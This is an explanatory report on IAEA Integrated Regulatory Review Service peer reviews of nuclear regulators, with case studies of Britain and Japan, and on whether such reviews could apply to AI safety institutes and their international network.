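# Peer review between AI safety institutes on the model of nuclear regulators

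## What is a regulator peer review, and why consider one for AI safety institutes?

A regulator peer review is an examination of one country's safety regulator by regulators from other countries. Since 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent teams of foreign regulators to review nuclear regulators in countries that ask for it. Governments began to set up AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test the most advanced AI systems, and ten of these bodies now belong to an international network. They compare methods and test models together, but they have no known arrangement for reviewing one another. Whether the nuclear reviews would be a good pattern for them depends largely on how much it matters that most AI institutes have no enforcement powers, while a nuclear regulator can stop a reactor from running.

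### Regulators, inspections and peer reviews

A regulator is a public body that makes sure companies in an industry follow safety rules. In nuclear safety, the IAEA divides the job into five core processes: authorisation, review and assessment, inspection, enforcement, and writing regulations and guides. Authorisation, or licensing, is the legal power to permit an activity, attach conditions to it or forbid it. A company needs a licence to run a reactor, and because it wants to keep that licence, it has reason to take the regulator's other work seriously.

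*Peer Review*, Pagani's study of the practice at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines peer review as an assessment of one state's performance by other states. It shares with scientific journal review the idea that people who do the same work are well placed to judge it, but the two otherwise have little in common. The aim is to help the reviewed state make better policy, adopt best practices and meet established standards. The OECD carries out dozens of these reviews every year. They bring no penalty, and any force they have comes from what Pagani calls peer pressure. A government that hears criticism from its equals, perhaps in public, has a reason to act on it.

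A peer reviewer comes by invitation and gives advice. An inspector has legal authority to visit without an invitation, and looks for rule breaches that can lead to a sanction. An auditor checks records or practices against fixed criteria and gives a verdict that others, such as investors, rely on. These roles overlap in practice, since peer reviewers may also work from written criteria and visit sites.

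*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) ranks ways of monitoring states by how intrusive they are. Self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate, is among the least intrusive. Bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, go further by monitoring whether states have adopted good regulation and, in some cases, whether they enforce it. Inspections of large data centres would be more intrusive than either, and Ho and colleagues warn that agreement gets harder to reach as monitoring deepens. A peer review of a nuclear regulator belongs near the less intrusive end. It goes further than self-reporting because outsiders examine the regulator, but they come only at the government's invitation.

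The IAEA's review is called the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, or IRRS. The agency created it in 2006 to replace several older, overlapping services, and by 2024 it had completed 149 review visits, called missions. The host first writes an assessment of itself. A team of typically 12 to 21 people, mostly experienced regulators from other countries, then spends nine to 15 days comparing the host's work with the IAEA's published safety standards. The team's report contains recommendations (where the host falls short of a safety requirement), suggestions (optional improvements) and good practices (arrangements better than those generally found elsewhere). Japan hosted a mission from 26 January to 6 February 2026 and received the report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

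An IRRS team looks at how a regulator does its job. Its reviews are separate from the IAEA's better-known safeguards inspections, which check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

### The institutes and their Network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups these two with Japan's and finds that all three are technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Other governments gave similar work to different kinds of offices, such as the European Union's AI Office, which is a regulator.

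Most of the institutes' work revolves around evaluations. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) defines these as empirical tests of what an AI system can do and how it behaves, with attention to risks such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological misuse. A team might give a model a series of hacking exercises, along with the software tools a human attacker would use, and count how many it completes. The count depends heavily on how well the team prompts and equips the model, which is known as elicitation. Poor elicitation produces a low score for a capable model. Adan and colleagues considered evaluations far from a solved problem in late 2024, because the methods of the time could not establish whether a model might act autonomously in unexpected ways, and it was uncertain how well test results carried over to the real world.

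International cooperation among the institutes goes back to the AI Seoul Summit, where governments issued a statement of intent on AI safety science on 21 May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out that the statement defines no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement lists coordinated research, shared information, best practices and jointly built evaluations only as things that cooperation "may include".

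The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and sets out four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. For testing, the members planned to work towards common best practices, possibly through joint exercises, and to share results from their domestic tests "as appropriate". The statement contains no provision for members to examine each other, and the Network had little structure for organising such examinations. Just before the launch, Adan and colleagues described it as having no secretariat of its own and no formal procedure for making decisions.

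The members met again in Vancouver, as the Australian Department of Industry reported. In San Diego, in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from their name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain also became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's press release on the meeting, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later, MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reported that the members had agreed on some principles for evaluations, including reproducibility and transparency.

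In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed its first best-practice document. According to UK AISI's account of the meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable, improve elicitation, and log and debug tests. The members plan to work next on other shared problems, especially how to test AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

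### Who checks the institutes?

The July document advises third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI systems. The UK AISI account mentions no procedure for the institutes to show one another that they follow this advice themselves.

This matters because people rely on the institutes' results. Developers have given some institutes access to models before release, and evaluations are a core part of developers' safety commitments. Governments need the institutes for tests that touch on national security, which few outsiders could run. Suppose an institute reports that a model gives hardly any help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A minister reading the report cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

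The public knows even less, partly for good reason. UK AISI reports that the Canadian institute has argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive details, such as test data on chemical, biological or cyber hazards. Publishing those details could help attackers, or spoil the tests if the material ended up in a model's training data. The public therefore can't fully check the most sensitive work. Colleagues from another institute might be allowed to see more of it, though probably not all.

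Private evaluators already face demands of this sort. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers organisations that work inside AI companies to assess their models and practices. The signatories want these evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about their methods and the access a company has granted. The letter is not about government institutes, but some of its concerns apply to them too. An institute that cannot compel a company to hand over a model depends on the company's goodwill, and IAPS notes that critics feared the early institutes' closeness to industry would make them less impartial.

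Parliaments and public auditors can investigate an institute as they can any other public body, but they are poorly placed to judge the quality of its elicitation. A search found no routine outside check on that kind of question.

The gap would become a bigger problem if the institutes began to depend on each other's findings. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI website that draws on a report by the policy organisation The Future Society, raises the possibility of mutual recognition, in which a test by one institute would gain credibility across the whole Network and developers would not have to repeat it. But this would also spread one institute's mistakes to nine others, unless they had some independent reason to trust its work. Joint tests and staff exchanges, which the essay also recommends, would give them some reason, and a review of how each institute does its testing might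 give them more.

### Why look to the nuclear case, and where doubt begins

Nobody seems to have published a plan for such reviews, though this rests on only two web searches and one search of a preprint archive. The closest proposal predates the institutes. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions as meeting international standards of oversight. Participating states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict exports of specialised chips to those countries. Like the IRRS, the scheme would examine a state's oversight and leave companies to domestic regulators. However, an uncertified country could lose markets, whereas the host of an IRRS mission receives a list of things to improve.

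Work on the Network itself focuses on more ordinary cooperation. Adan and colleagues recommend working groups, a secretariat, joint funding and better channels for information, but do not propose mutual reviews. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that seek lessons for AI in nuclear history, and found discussions of failed plans for international control of the atom, deterrence, controls on chips modelled on those for uranium, and liability law. The IAEA comes up often as a model for setting standards, monitoring compliance and running safeguards. Hatz does not report peer review among regulators as one of the lessons. Applying the IRRS to AI institutes is therefore an extrapolation from the nuclear case.

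The case for extending nuclear peer review to AI safety institutes is that it demands little of governments. Each state remains ultimately responsible for safety on its own territory. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, describes the missions as a service available to member states on request. The reviewers work as regulators in their own countries, and the IAEA selects them in consultation with the host. Their recommendations are not binding, and the agency can only encourage the host to publish the report and invite a team back. Countries with small nuclear industries can also take part, because the IAEA runs missions regardless of the number and type of facilities. The network of AI safety institutes, whose members range from the United States to Kenya, would need similar flexibility.

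Some of the standard objections to nuclear analogies apply to peer review more than others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which defends the idea of an IAEA for AI, names three: states do not agree about the risks, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA has failed at its own task. Intangibility is a serious obstacle for inspectors, who have to find and count something, but it hardly matters for reviewers who interview staff and read test procedures. Disagreement about risks is the harder problem, because a review needs a written standard that host and visitors both accept. The IAEA's safety standards reflect an international consensus on what a high level of safety requires, whereas the Network has only one best-practice document, which is less than six months old.

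The 2025 paper answers that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. Even if they do, that doesn't mean they agree on how to test for the danger. The paper's account of the IAEA's early years supports a better answer, which is that a limited standard may be enough to begin with. The agency's first safeguards guidelines, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and were expanded later.

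A more serious doubt is that most of the institutes are not regulators. They grant no licences, carry out no inspections with legal force and impose no penalties, so three of the five core processes that an IRRS mission examines have no counterpart in their work. They do assess AI systems, and some of them write guidance. A team using the nuclear questionnaire would find much of it irrelevant and would have few questions about running tests, which is what the institutes mainly do. The EU's AI Office, which has regulatory authority, is closer to the usual host of a mission. For the other members, reviewers would need a different set of questions, and it is not obvious that they could draw these from nuclear experience.

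## How does a nuclear regulator review work, from request to follow-up?

An IRRS review is a long process with two short visits. The United Kingdom requested one in March 2018 and hosted the follow-up in January 2024, but the two visits together took less than three weeks. The host's own staff did most of the remaining work. A version for AI institutes would therefore be mainly a self-examination, which outsiders would later check.

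The rules are in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), a 107-page manual that replaced a 2013 edition. The agency's website for the service, *IRRS home*, describes the same procedure step by step.

### The request and the self-assessment

A government normally applies to the IAEA two or three years before it wants the mission, and the agency encourages it to request the follow-up at the same time. Sometimes the agency starts the process by sending a draft proposal to a country it thinks would benefit. After accepting a request, the agency appoints a staff member as coordinator, and the host names a liaison officer.

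The long lead time allows time for the self-assessment, which usually takes more than nine months. The IAEA's method is SARIS (Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety), which the agency's *SARIS Guidelines* (2014) divide into five phases. In the first, preparation, senior managers commit staff and money and appoint a project manager. The project manager proposes the scope and prepares a questionnaire, with criteria for judging the answers.

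In the answering phase, a team responds to the questions and attaches supporting documents to each response. The team ideally includes junior staff as well as managers. The guidelines tell respondents to describe the regulator as it is now and leave out planned improvements. They also advise people to answer in groups.

A different team then analyzes the answers. As far as possible, its members are people who did not answer the questions, and they can interview respondents or ask for more evidence. If the two teams disagree, the project manager decides. In the fourth phase, action planning, senior managers sort the results into four grades, from 0 (non-compliance) to 3 (good compliance), and write a plan that deals with grades 0 and 1 first. In the last phase, the regulator carries out the plan and checks whether its performance improves. The host should finish the first four phases well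 before the mission, because the visiting team needs the results.

Everyone involved in the self-assessment works for the host, so the roles are only partly separate. Senior managers are not supposed to influence the respondents or the analysts, but they choose the project manager and assign the grades. Even so, the IAEA considers self-assessment to be often a better motivator than an assessment by outside experts.

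The British case gives some support to that view. According to the UK government's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission 2019* (2020), the country's self-assessment had already identified many of the problems that the mission team later reported, and work on them had begun or was planned. The visit itself may have added little, but the prospect of it may have prompted the regulators to look for problems. The mission team concluded that preparing for the review had "re-energized cooperation" among the regulators, though a review team has some interest in reaching that conclusion.

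### Agreeing the scope

Six to nine months before the mission, the team leader and the IAEA coordinator meet the host's senior managers to agree terms of reference. These set the scope, the main dates and what each side must provide.

The scope is made up of twelve modules. Modules 1 to 4 cover what every country needs, whatever it regulates: the government's responsibilities for safety, its part in international arrangements, the organisation and staffing of the regulator, and the regulator's management system. Modules 5 to 9 cover the five core processes, from authorisation to writing regulations and guides. Reviewers look at how the regulator applies these processes to each type of facility or activity, such as power stations, radioactive waste or the medical use of radiation. Module 10 covers emergency preparedness. Modules 11 and 12 are optional. Module 11 covers the overlap between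 safety and security, and module 12 is for countries starting a nuclear power programme.

A full-scope mission covers modules 1 to 10. A government that wants to leave out an agency or a type of facility must justify the omission, and the IAEA then conducts a limited-scope mission. Britain's earlier missions concentrated on nuclear safety. Its 2019 mission was the first to also cover radiation safety, and it involved 16 regulatory bodies and 11 government departments.

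Readers of a mission report need to know its scope, since a lack of criticism may only mean that the team did not review an area. Even a full-scope mission examines only a sample. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Kingdom* (2020) describes the authorities the team interviewed as representative of British regulators, and does not discuss every relevant authority in every chapter. The team asked the government to apply the findings to areas outside the review.

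A full-scope mission also includes policy discussions, in which the team and the host exchange experience on a problem that the host usually chooses. The two topics in January 2024 were how to regulate innovation and how to recruit and keep staff. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024), the visitors explained how their own regulators talk to reactor designers before any licence application. Some publish a protocol stating which information will stay confidential. The visitors also cautioned that a regulator should not end up promoting a company's technology, and that the public should know who pays for these early talks.

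On staffing, some visitors' regulators set their own pay. Others had tried promoting specialists without giving them people to manage, which worked in some places and caused trouble in others. The report lists these experiences without naming the countries or saying which approach was best.

Both topics would be familiar to an AI institute, which has to work closely with companies before they release a model and competes with them for specialists. The policy discussion is probably the easiest part of an IRRS mission to adapt for AI, because participants can compare experiences without first agreeing on a detailed standard.

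### The reviewers and their visit

The team leader is a senior regulator from another country with long experience of IRRS missions. The IAEA recruits the other members from a pool of experts. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency either invites people individually or asks governments for someone with a particular expertise. The host has a say in the choice, which helps to avoid conflicts of interest. At least half of the reviewers should have taken part in a mission before, as reviewers or on the host's side, and the newcomers should ideally have had training. The agency has trained 120 people in three courses but still describes finding enough leaders and experts each year as a continuous challenge.

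The 2019 mission to Britain had 18 reviewers from 14 countries, led by Ramzi Jammal of Canada with Fabien Féron of France as deputy. Two of the reviewers came from Ireland and Australia, which have no nuclear power stations, so a country doesn't need a large nuclear industry to supply a useful reviewer. The countries involved don't have to be political friends either. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* lists regulators from the United States, Russia, Pakistan and Britain among the 20 outside experts on a full-scope mission to China. The IAEA also arranged a mission to itself in autumn 2024, when a team reviewed the agency's internal rules on radiation safety (World Nuclear News, *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*, 2024).

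Two months before the visit, the host sends the team its advance reference material. This contains the self-assessment with its action plan, a summary for each module and other relevant documents, all in English. The 2019 report takes more than 20 pages just to list what the British bodies supplied. Reviewers study the part that concerns them and compare first impressions at a team meeting the day before the mission opens.

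During the mission, the reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch the regulator at work. In Britain, they joined inspections at a nuclear power station, a hospital, an industrial radiography site and a waste facility. Direct observation matters because inspectors may not follow their manual, even if it is excellent, and a self-assessment or interview might not reveal this.

The team writes its report before it leaves. In the British follow-up, the team was scheduled to spend the first days on interviews and much of the rest on drafting. The host read the draft and sent written comments, which the two sides then discussed. At the exit meeting the team leader presented the results.

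After a mission, the host has a few weeks to check the facts again, and the IAEA expects to complete the final report within two months of receiving the host's comments. The findings do not usually change at this stage, so any argument about substance has to happen during the visit. Outsiders see only the final report and can't tell how much the host's comments softened it.

Publication is up to the host. Britain has published both of its reports, but slowly. The first came out on 9 July 2020, more than eight months after the team had left, according to the UK government's *Nuclear and radiological safety* (2020). Lithuania was much faster after its May 2026 mission. Its nuclear regulator, VATESI, announced publication in *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026) on 20 July, less than two months after the mission ended.

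### What counts as a finding

IAEA safety standards come in three levels. Safety Fundamentals state the objective and principles of protection, Safety Requirements set the conditions a country must meet, and Safety Guides advise on how to meet them. The main document for an IRRS mission is GSR Part 1, a set of requirements covering the government, the law and the regulator. Other requirements apply depending on the mission's scope.

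Each recommendation must cite the safety requirement that the host falls short of, name the body responsible and use the word "should". A suggestion must also have a written basis, but this can be a guide or another IAEA document, and it uses the words "should consider". The team can call an arrangement a "good performance" if it is notable but not quite a good practice.

Two findings from 2019 illustrate the difference between a recommendation and a suggestion. The team recommended that Britain publish a single formal statement of its national policy and strategy for safety, citing the requirement that governments establish one. It also cited a requirement on coordination between regulators, but only suggested that the government consider improving its arrangements. Since both kinds of finding can cite a requirement, the reviewers have to judge whether the host's arrangements fall short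 of it or merely could be better.

The citation rule stops reviewers from presenting their own country's habits as obligations, because a host can always ask which requirement it has failed to meet. The Network's best-practice document only offers advice, so a team of AI evaluators could make suggestions and identify good practices today but would have little basis for recommendations in the IRRS sense.

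### The British findings from 2019 to 2024

Britain kept fairly close to the IAEA's timetable, except that it gave shorter notice and held the follow-up slightly late.

| Step | Usual timing | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Two to three years before the mission | March 2018, 19 months before |
| Preparatory meeting | Six to nine months before | 15–17 April 2019 |
| Advance material | Two months before | August 2019 |
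| Mission | 9 to 15 days | 14–25 October 2019 |
| Follow-up | Two to four years after the mission | 23–29 January 2024 |

The 2019 team made 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. According to the UK government, most of them concerned the regulators' internal processes. The team also identified two good practices. One was the way ONR, the nuclear regulator, organises its staff, which the reviewers thought had improved hiring, training and planning. The other was the use of specialist police advisers to help environmental regulators with the security of radioactive sources.

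After a mission, the host revises the action plan from its self-assessment to take account of the findings, and the follow-up checks progress on each one. Seven foreign regulators carried out Britain's follow-up in 2024, and six had been on the original team. Those six knew the background, but they were also judging the response to their own advice. The team closed 19 recommendations and ten suggestions, about two-thirds of the total. That should leave five recommendations and nine suggestions open, but the list of open items at the back of the report contains only seven suggestions. The team also made four new recommendations and two new suggestions.

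Closing a finding can mean several things. In one case, the team had asked for a single statement of safety policy. The government published a booklet in April 2021 setting out the work of 11 departments and 15 regulators, and the team closed the recommendation. But the booklet also stated that the law ensures all regulators have enough money and staff. The team learned that some regulators had cut back their oversight because of vacancies, and that the government had given regulators extra duties without extra funds, so it made a new recommendation that the government ensure all of them have adequate resources.

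Another recommendation was to change the law in two ways. Parliament changed the conditions for releasing old nuclear sites from control in the Energy Act 2023. The second change would bring a planned underground store for nuclear waste under ONR's licensing regime. The government had made clear that it intended to do this, but it had not amended the regulations and thought this might take another two or three years. The team closed the original recommendation and issued a new one for the unfinished change, so a reader who looks only at the number of closed items would count the original as complete.

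The team closed some findings before the work was finished, on the basis of "progress made and confidence in effective completion". It did this for the Scottish Environment Protection Agency, which in 2019 had no training programme or staffing plan for its radioactive substances unit, where it was 35% understaffed. By 2024 the agency had defined the skills needed for each post and compiled a directory of training courses, but it still had no staffing plan and a quarter of the posts were empty.

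The review team was stricter with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees radiation at work. In 2019 the team had told HSE to employ more radiation inspectors. HSE obtained funding to increase its specialists from five to nine and ran six recruitment campaigns, but it could not find enough suitable applicants. In 2024 it still had five specialists, two of them trainees, and the team left the recommendation open. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, had received similar advice. It grew from six staff to ten, helped by competitive salaries, and the team closed that recommendation.

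The contrast suggests that a review can identify a staff shortage but cannot do much about the pay that causes it. The 2019 recommendation was directed at HSE, but in 2024 the team addressed a new one to the UK government, which had more power, and asked it to create the conditions for recruitment, including competitive salaries for experts. A body without licensing powers can have the same staffing problem, and reviewers could examine it in much the same way.

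Both British reports warn that the number of findings is "in no way a measure" of the state of a country's safety infrastructure and should not be compared between countries. For example, one British recommendation, that seven regulators improve how they write and update guidance, counted as a single finding. Had the team addressed each regulator separately, the total would have risen by six with no change in safety. The number also depends on how many bodies and activities the mission covers. Ranking AI institutes by such counts would have the same faults, and might discourage institutes from agreeing to a wide scope.

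In the UK government's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow up mission 2024* (2024), ministers acknowledged that three of the four new recommendations were about resources. They promised to report on these, and on the recommendations still open from 2019, at the next IRRS mission. They gave no date for that mission, and missions usually take place every ten years.

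## Did the reviews change the nuclear regulators that had them?

Regulators that host an IRRS mission usually do most of what the reviewers advise, according to the reviewers who come back to check. It is much harder to tell whether the regulators would have made the same changes without the review.

An IRRS team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator in June 2007, less than four years before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. The team missed the regulator's worst weakness, and Japan took about ten years to act on one of the team's best recommendations. Three more IRRS teams have visited the agency that replaced the regulator.

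### What the closure rate measures

The main figures come from the IAEA, which runs the review service. Its latest analysis covers 24 initial missions and 15 follow-ups between 2018 and 2022. The follow-up teams reviewed 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85% of them. The rate ranged from 50% to 98% across countries, and only four countries exceeded 90%. Britain's 2024 rate of about two-thirds would be well below the average.

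The roughly 100 findings that stayed open were mostly about nuclear laws, the regulator's funding and staff, expertise, national safety policy, radioactive waste, and coordination between authorities. A regulator cannot settle most of these alone, because it needs a parliament to pass the law or a finance ministry to pay. Reviewers on initial missions often find fault with licensing procedures too, but the IAEA does not list these among the issues that stay open, presumably because a regulator can fix them with its own staff.

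The pattern has exceptions. Regulators are also slow to finish their management systems (the written rules for how an organisation plans, carries out and checks its work) and to improve their inspection programmes, though they largely control both. Still, an AI institute would probably also find it easier to change what it controls than what it doesn't. It could rewrite its test procedures after a review, but its budget depends on ministers, and its access to models often depends on companies.

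A closure rate of 85% is limited evidence that the reviews changed regulators. It excludes countries that never invite a team back, because the host has to request the follow-up. It counts every finding equally, whether the remedy is a new law or a revised manual. Fellow regulators decide when to close a finding, and they sometimes do so before the host has finished the work, as they did in Britain.

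The IAEA also did not count how many similar improvements other regulators made in the same years without a review, so there is nothing to compare the figure with. A government that volunteers for a mission is probably keener to improve than one that doesn't, so hosts might do well even if the visits had no effect. European Union countries are a partial exception, because they must host a mission every ten years, as a Slovak regulator pointed out in the IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*. The obligation brings in reluctant hosts, but it also leaves no unreviewed EU regulators to compare them with.

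Even a complete and lasting reform of how a regulator works does not prove that nuclear plants became safer. Serious accidents are too rare for researchers to detect a review's effect by counting them. Researchers would have to measure something closer to the regulator's daily work, such as how quickly its inspectors find faults, before and after a mission. The IAEA's analysis includes no such measure.

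### Japan before the accident

In 2007, ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). They looked only at its regulation of nuclear power plants. The government had set up NISA in 2001 within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear energy.

The IAEA required regulators to be effectively independent of organisations that promote nuclear technology. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), NISA met that requirement. The team noted that the law obliged the minister to put safety before promotion if the two conflicted. It only suggested that future legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly.

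The 2007 mission's worst mistake was to accept a legal assurance as enough evidence of NISA's independence, even though the team had a suitable standard and knew NISA's position within the ministry. *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (Associated Press, 2016) reports that government, parliamentary and private investigations after the Fukushima accident blamed collusion between regulators and the industry, among other things. The 2007 reviewers, by contrast, had the impression that NISA tended to overrule operators without listening to them, and they advised it to build more trust with the industry.

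The team saw that Japan had no legal rules for severe accidents, those worse than its plants were designed to withstand, because officials considered preventive measures sufficient. NISA had urged companies to prepare for such accidents voluntarily. The team made only a suggestion, that NISA should "continue to develop" a systematic approach to them. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi.

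The team was firmer about inspections. Japanese law set out the type and frequency of inspections in detail, and inspectors could interview staff or demand certain documents only at specified times. Outside those times, they sometimes depended on what the report calls a "gentlemen's agreement" with the plant's operator. The team cited the IAEA's requirement that inspection be a continuing activity, both announced and unannounced, and recommended that inspectors have the authority to inspect at any time.

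The reviewers also recommended that NISA make sure companies learned from incidents abroad. The Japanese had usually taken no countermeasures after foreign incidents, and had struggled to see a fault's relevance until something similar happened in Japan. This was good advice, and foreign reviewers are well suited to give it.

However, the report's summary did not give these problems much weight. It named five matters for high priority:

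- the division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that checked NISA's licensing reviews;
- human and organisational factors in safety;
- a staffing plan;
- relations with industry;
- NISA's management system.

The list included neither inspectors' access nor severe accidents. The summary began with the finding that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety. The report also credited Japan with more than a dozen good practices, whereas the 2019 mission to Britain found two. The IAEA discourages such comparisons, but the gap suggests that reviewers used to praise more freely.

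Better advice may not have prevented the Fukushima accident. An IRRS team reviews the regulator and does not check whether each plant can survive a tsunami. Inspectors with free access could not have prevented the flooding, although binding rules on severe accidents might have left the plant better prepared. But the IAEA describes a mission as "an adequate indicator" of how effective a country's regulatory oversight is, and the 2007 mission to Japan did not meet that description.

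The 2007 team approved an arrangement that looked very poor four years later, even though the team was senior and international and had a detailed written standard, which reviewers of AI institutes would lack. This matters for any AI institute that hopes to use a review to show others that its work is reliable.

### The same finding nine years later

Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in September 2012, and an IRRS team reviewed it in January 2016. The IAEA (2016) listed two good practices when it announced the results: the quick creation of an independent regulator with greater powers, and new rules that took account of the accident, including rules on natural hazards and severe accidents. These changes went well beyond what the 2007 team had asked for, and the accident is a far more likely cause than the review.

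The inspection law had hardly changed. The 2016 team found that inspectors still had free access only during set periods and needed the operator's agreement at other times. The inspectors made no unannounced inspections. At some facilities the law required them to check every primary weld, which the team thought might blur the operator's own responsibility for safety.

Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said that the 2007 mission had raised the same issue and that Japan had never acted on it. This Associated Press paraphrase may be slightly too strong, because NISA was already trying to get around the restrictions in 2007 by letting inspectors observe work between official inspections. But the two teams described nearly the same restrictions, so Shima was right that Japan had not fixed the law.

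This time Japan acted. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020) gives the fullest account. Soon after the 2016 mission, the NRA set up a study team of its commissioners, officials and outside experts. The team chose the American system of reactor oversight as a model, and the NRA sent several employees to the United States to train in it. Under this system, inspectors look at indicators of a plant's performance as well as their own findings, and concentrate on what matters most for safety. Parliament changed the law in April 2017, less than 15 months after the mission. Inspectors gained free access to all facilities at any time, and they tried out the new methods for about two years.

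The same advice worked in 2016 and not in 2007 partly because the accident had made weak regulation a national issue, and the NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, openly accepted that the inspection system had to improve. The wording of the recommendation may also have mattered. In 2007 the team told NISA to make sure its inspectors had the authority they needed, although NISA could not change the law by itself. The 2016 recommendation was addressed to the government.

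The inspection reform is the clearest sign that an IRRS mission changed a regulator. The timing fits, and the NRA presented the reform as its response to the recommendation. Even so, the advice had no effect until after a disaster and the creation of a new agency. Reviewers of an AI institute would do well to copy the 2016 wording. If an institute cannot get access to a model before release, reviewers will achieve little with a recommendation to the institute unless they also tell the government what it would have to do.

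### How the 2020 team judged the reforms

The follow-up team came in January 2020, and five of its 12 experts had also taken part in 2016. The team closed 10 of 13 recommendations and 12 of 13 suggestions, or 85% of the total, which is almost the same as the international average.

The team closed the inspection recommendation even though the new system was not due to start fully until April 2020. Inspectors were still working under the old legal requirements while practising the new methods, and the NRA had not yet drawn up detailed annual plans. The team was confident that the NRA would finish the work, and it closed at least four of the 22 findings on this basis. The team leader, Ramzi Jammal of Canada, still named the effective introduction of the new inspections as a challenge in the IAEA's announcement (IAEA, 2020).

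The team also closed a recommendation that the NRA had followed only in part. In 2016 the team had told the NRA to require planning for decommissioning at every stage in the life of nuclear and radiation facilities, and to set criteria for releasing old sites. By 2020 the NRA had made planning rules for nuclear facilities but had not finished the criteria for releasing sites. It had also decided that other users of radioactive sources did not need to consider decommissioning when they designed and built their facilities, because a national association already collected and disposed of the sources reliably.

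That may have been sensible, since a hospital's radioactive source poses much smaller risks than a reactor, and a rigid team might have insisted on useless paperwork. But it means a team may close a finding even when the host has rejected part of the advice.

The confidence in the inspection reform turned out to be justified, at least in that the new system is working. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力規制委員会の取組* (2026), a report on its work from April 2025 to February 2026, gives an example. In April 2025 the NRA moved one reactor at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant into a category for closer attention because of its performance indicators. Inspectors did an additional inspection in May, and the NRA returned the reactor to the normal category in July.

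The same report lists 20 inspection findings over the 11 months, all rated green, the lowest grade of safety significance. It doesn't compare them with what inspectors found under the old rules. A low count of serious findings could mean that the plants are safe or that inspectors overlook things, so these figures don't show whether the reform improved inspections.

### What came back in 2026

The mission of early 2026 brought 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff to Japan. By the Nuclear Regulation Authority's account, the team praised its clear leadership and transparent decisions. It regarded the NRA's meetings with all nuclear operators to review their emergency exercises as a possible model for the world. Its advice included three main points:

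- The NRA should apply a graded approach more consistently, especially in licensing. This means matching the strictness of regulation to the size of the risk.
- It should keep its expertise through a staffing strategy covering several years, and the government should give it more freedom in recruitment.
- It should document its management system better and put it fully into practice.

Reviewers had made the third point before. The 2007 team told NISA to continue developing its management system. The 2016 team advised the NRA to complete, document and fully implement one, and the 2020 team encouraged it to do the same. Japan may have been unusually slow, but more likely reviewers can make this finding about almost any organisation, since no management system is ever complete. A team with only two weeks might do better to spend less time on it.

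Staffing problems also recurred. Reviewers recommended that NISA work out the minimum staff it needed, at a time when the government was cutting administrative posts by 5% over five years. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) found that the NRA still needed to attract competent and experienced people. By 2020 the government had given the NRA more resources, and new inspectors had a two-year training programme, where earlier ones had received very little training. The nuclear industry association JAIF reported in September 2026 that the NRA had adopted a personnel strategy to deal with its ageing technical staff. The 2026 mission may have hastened this, but an agency with ageing experts would need such a strategy anyway.

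Governments also use the reviews to speak well of themselves. In *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Kaifu (2026) told the board less than a month after the visit that the IAEA had confirmed a further strengthening of Japan's regulatory framework. This is not improper, and the hope of praise may be one reason governments invite reviewers. But favourable findings become known sooner than the rest. In this case, the full report did not reach Japan until May.

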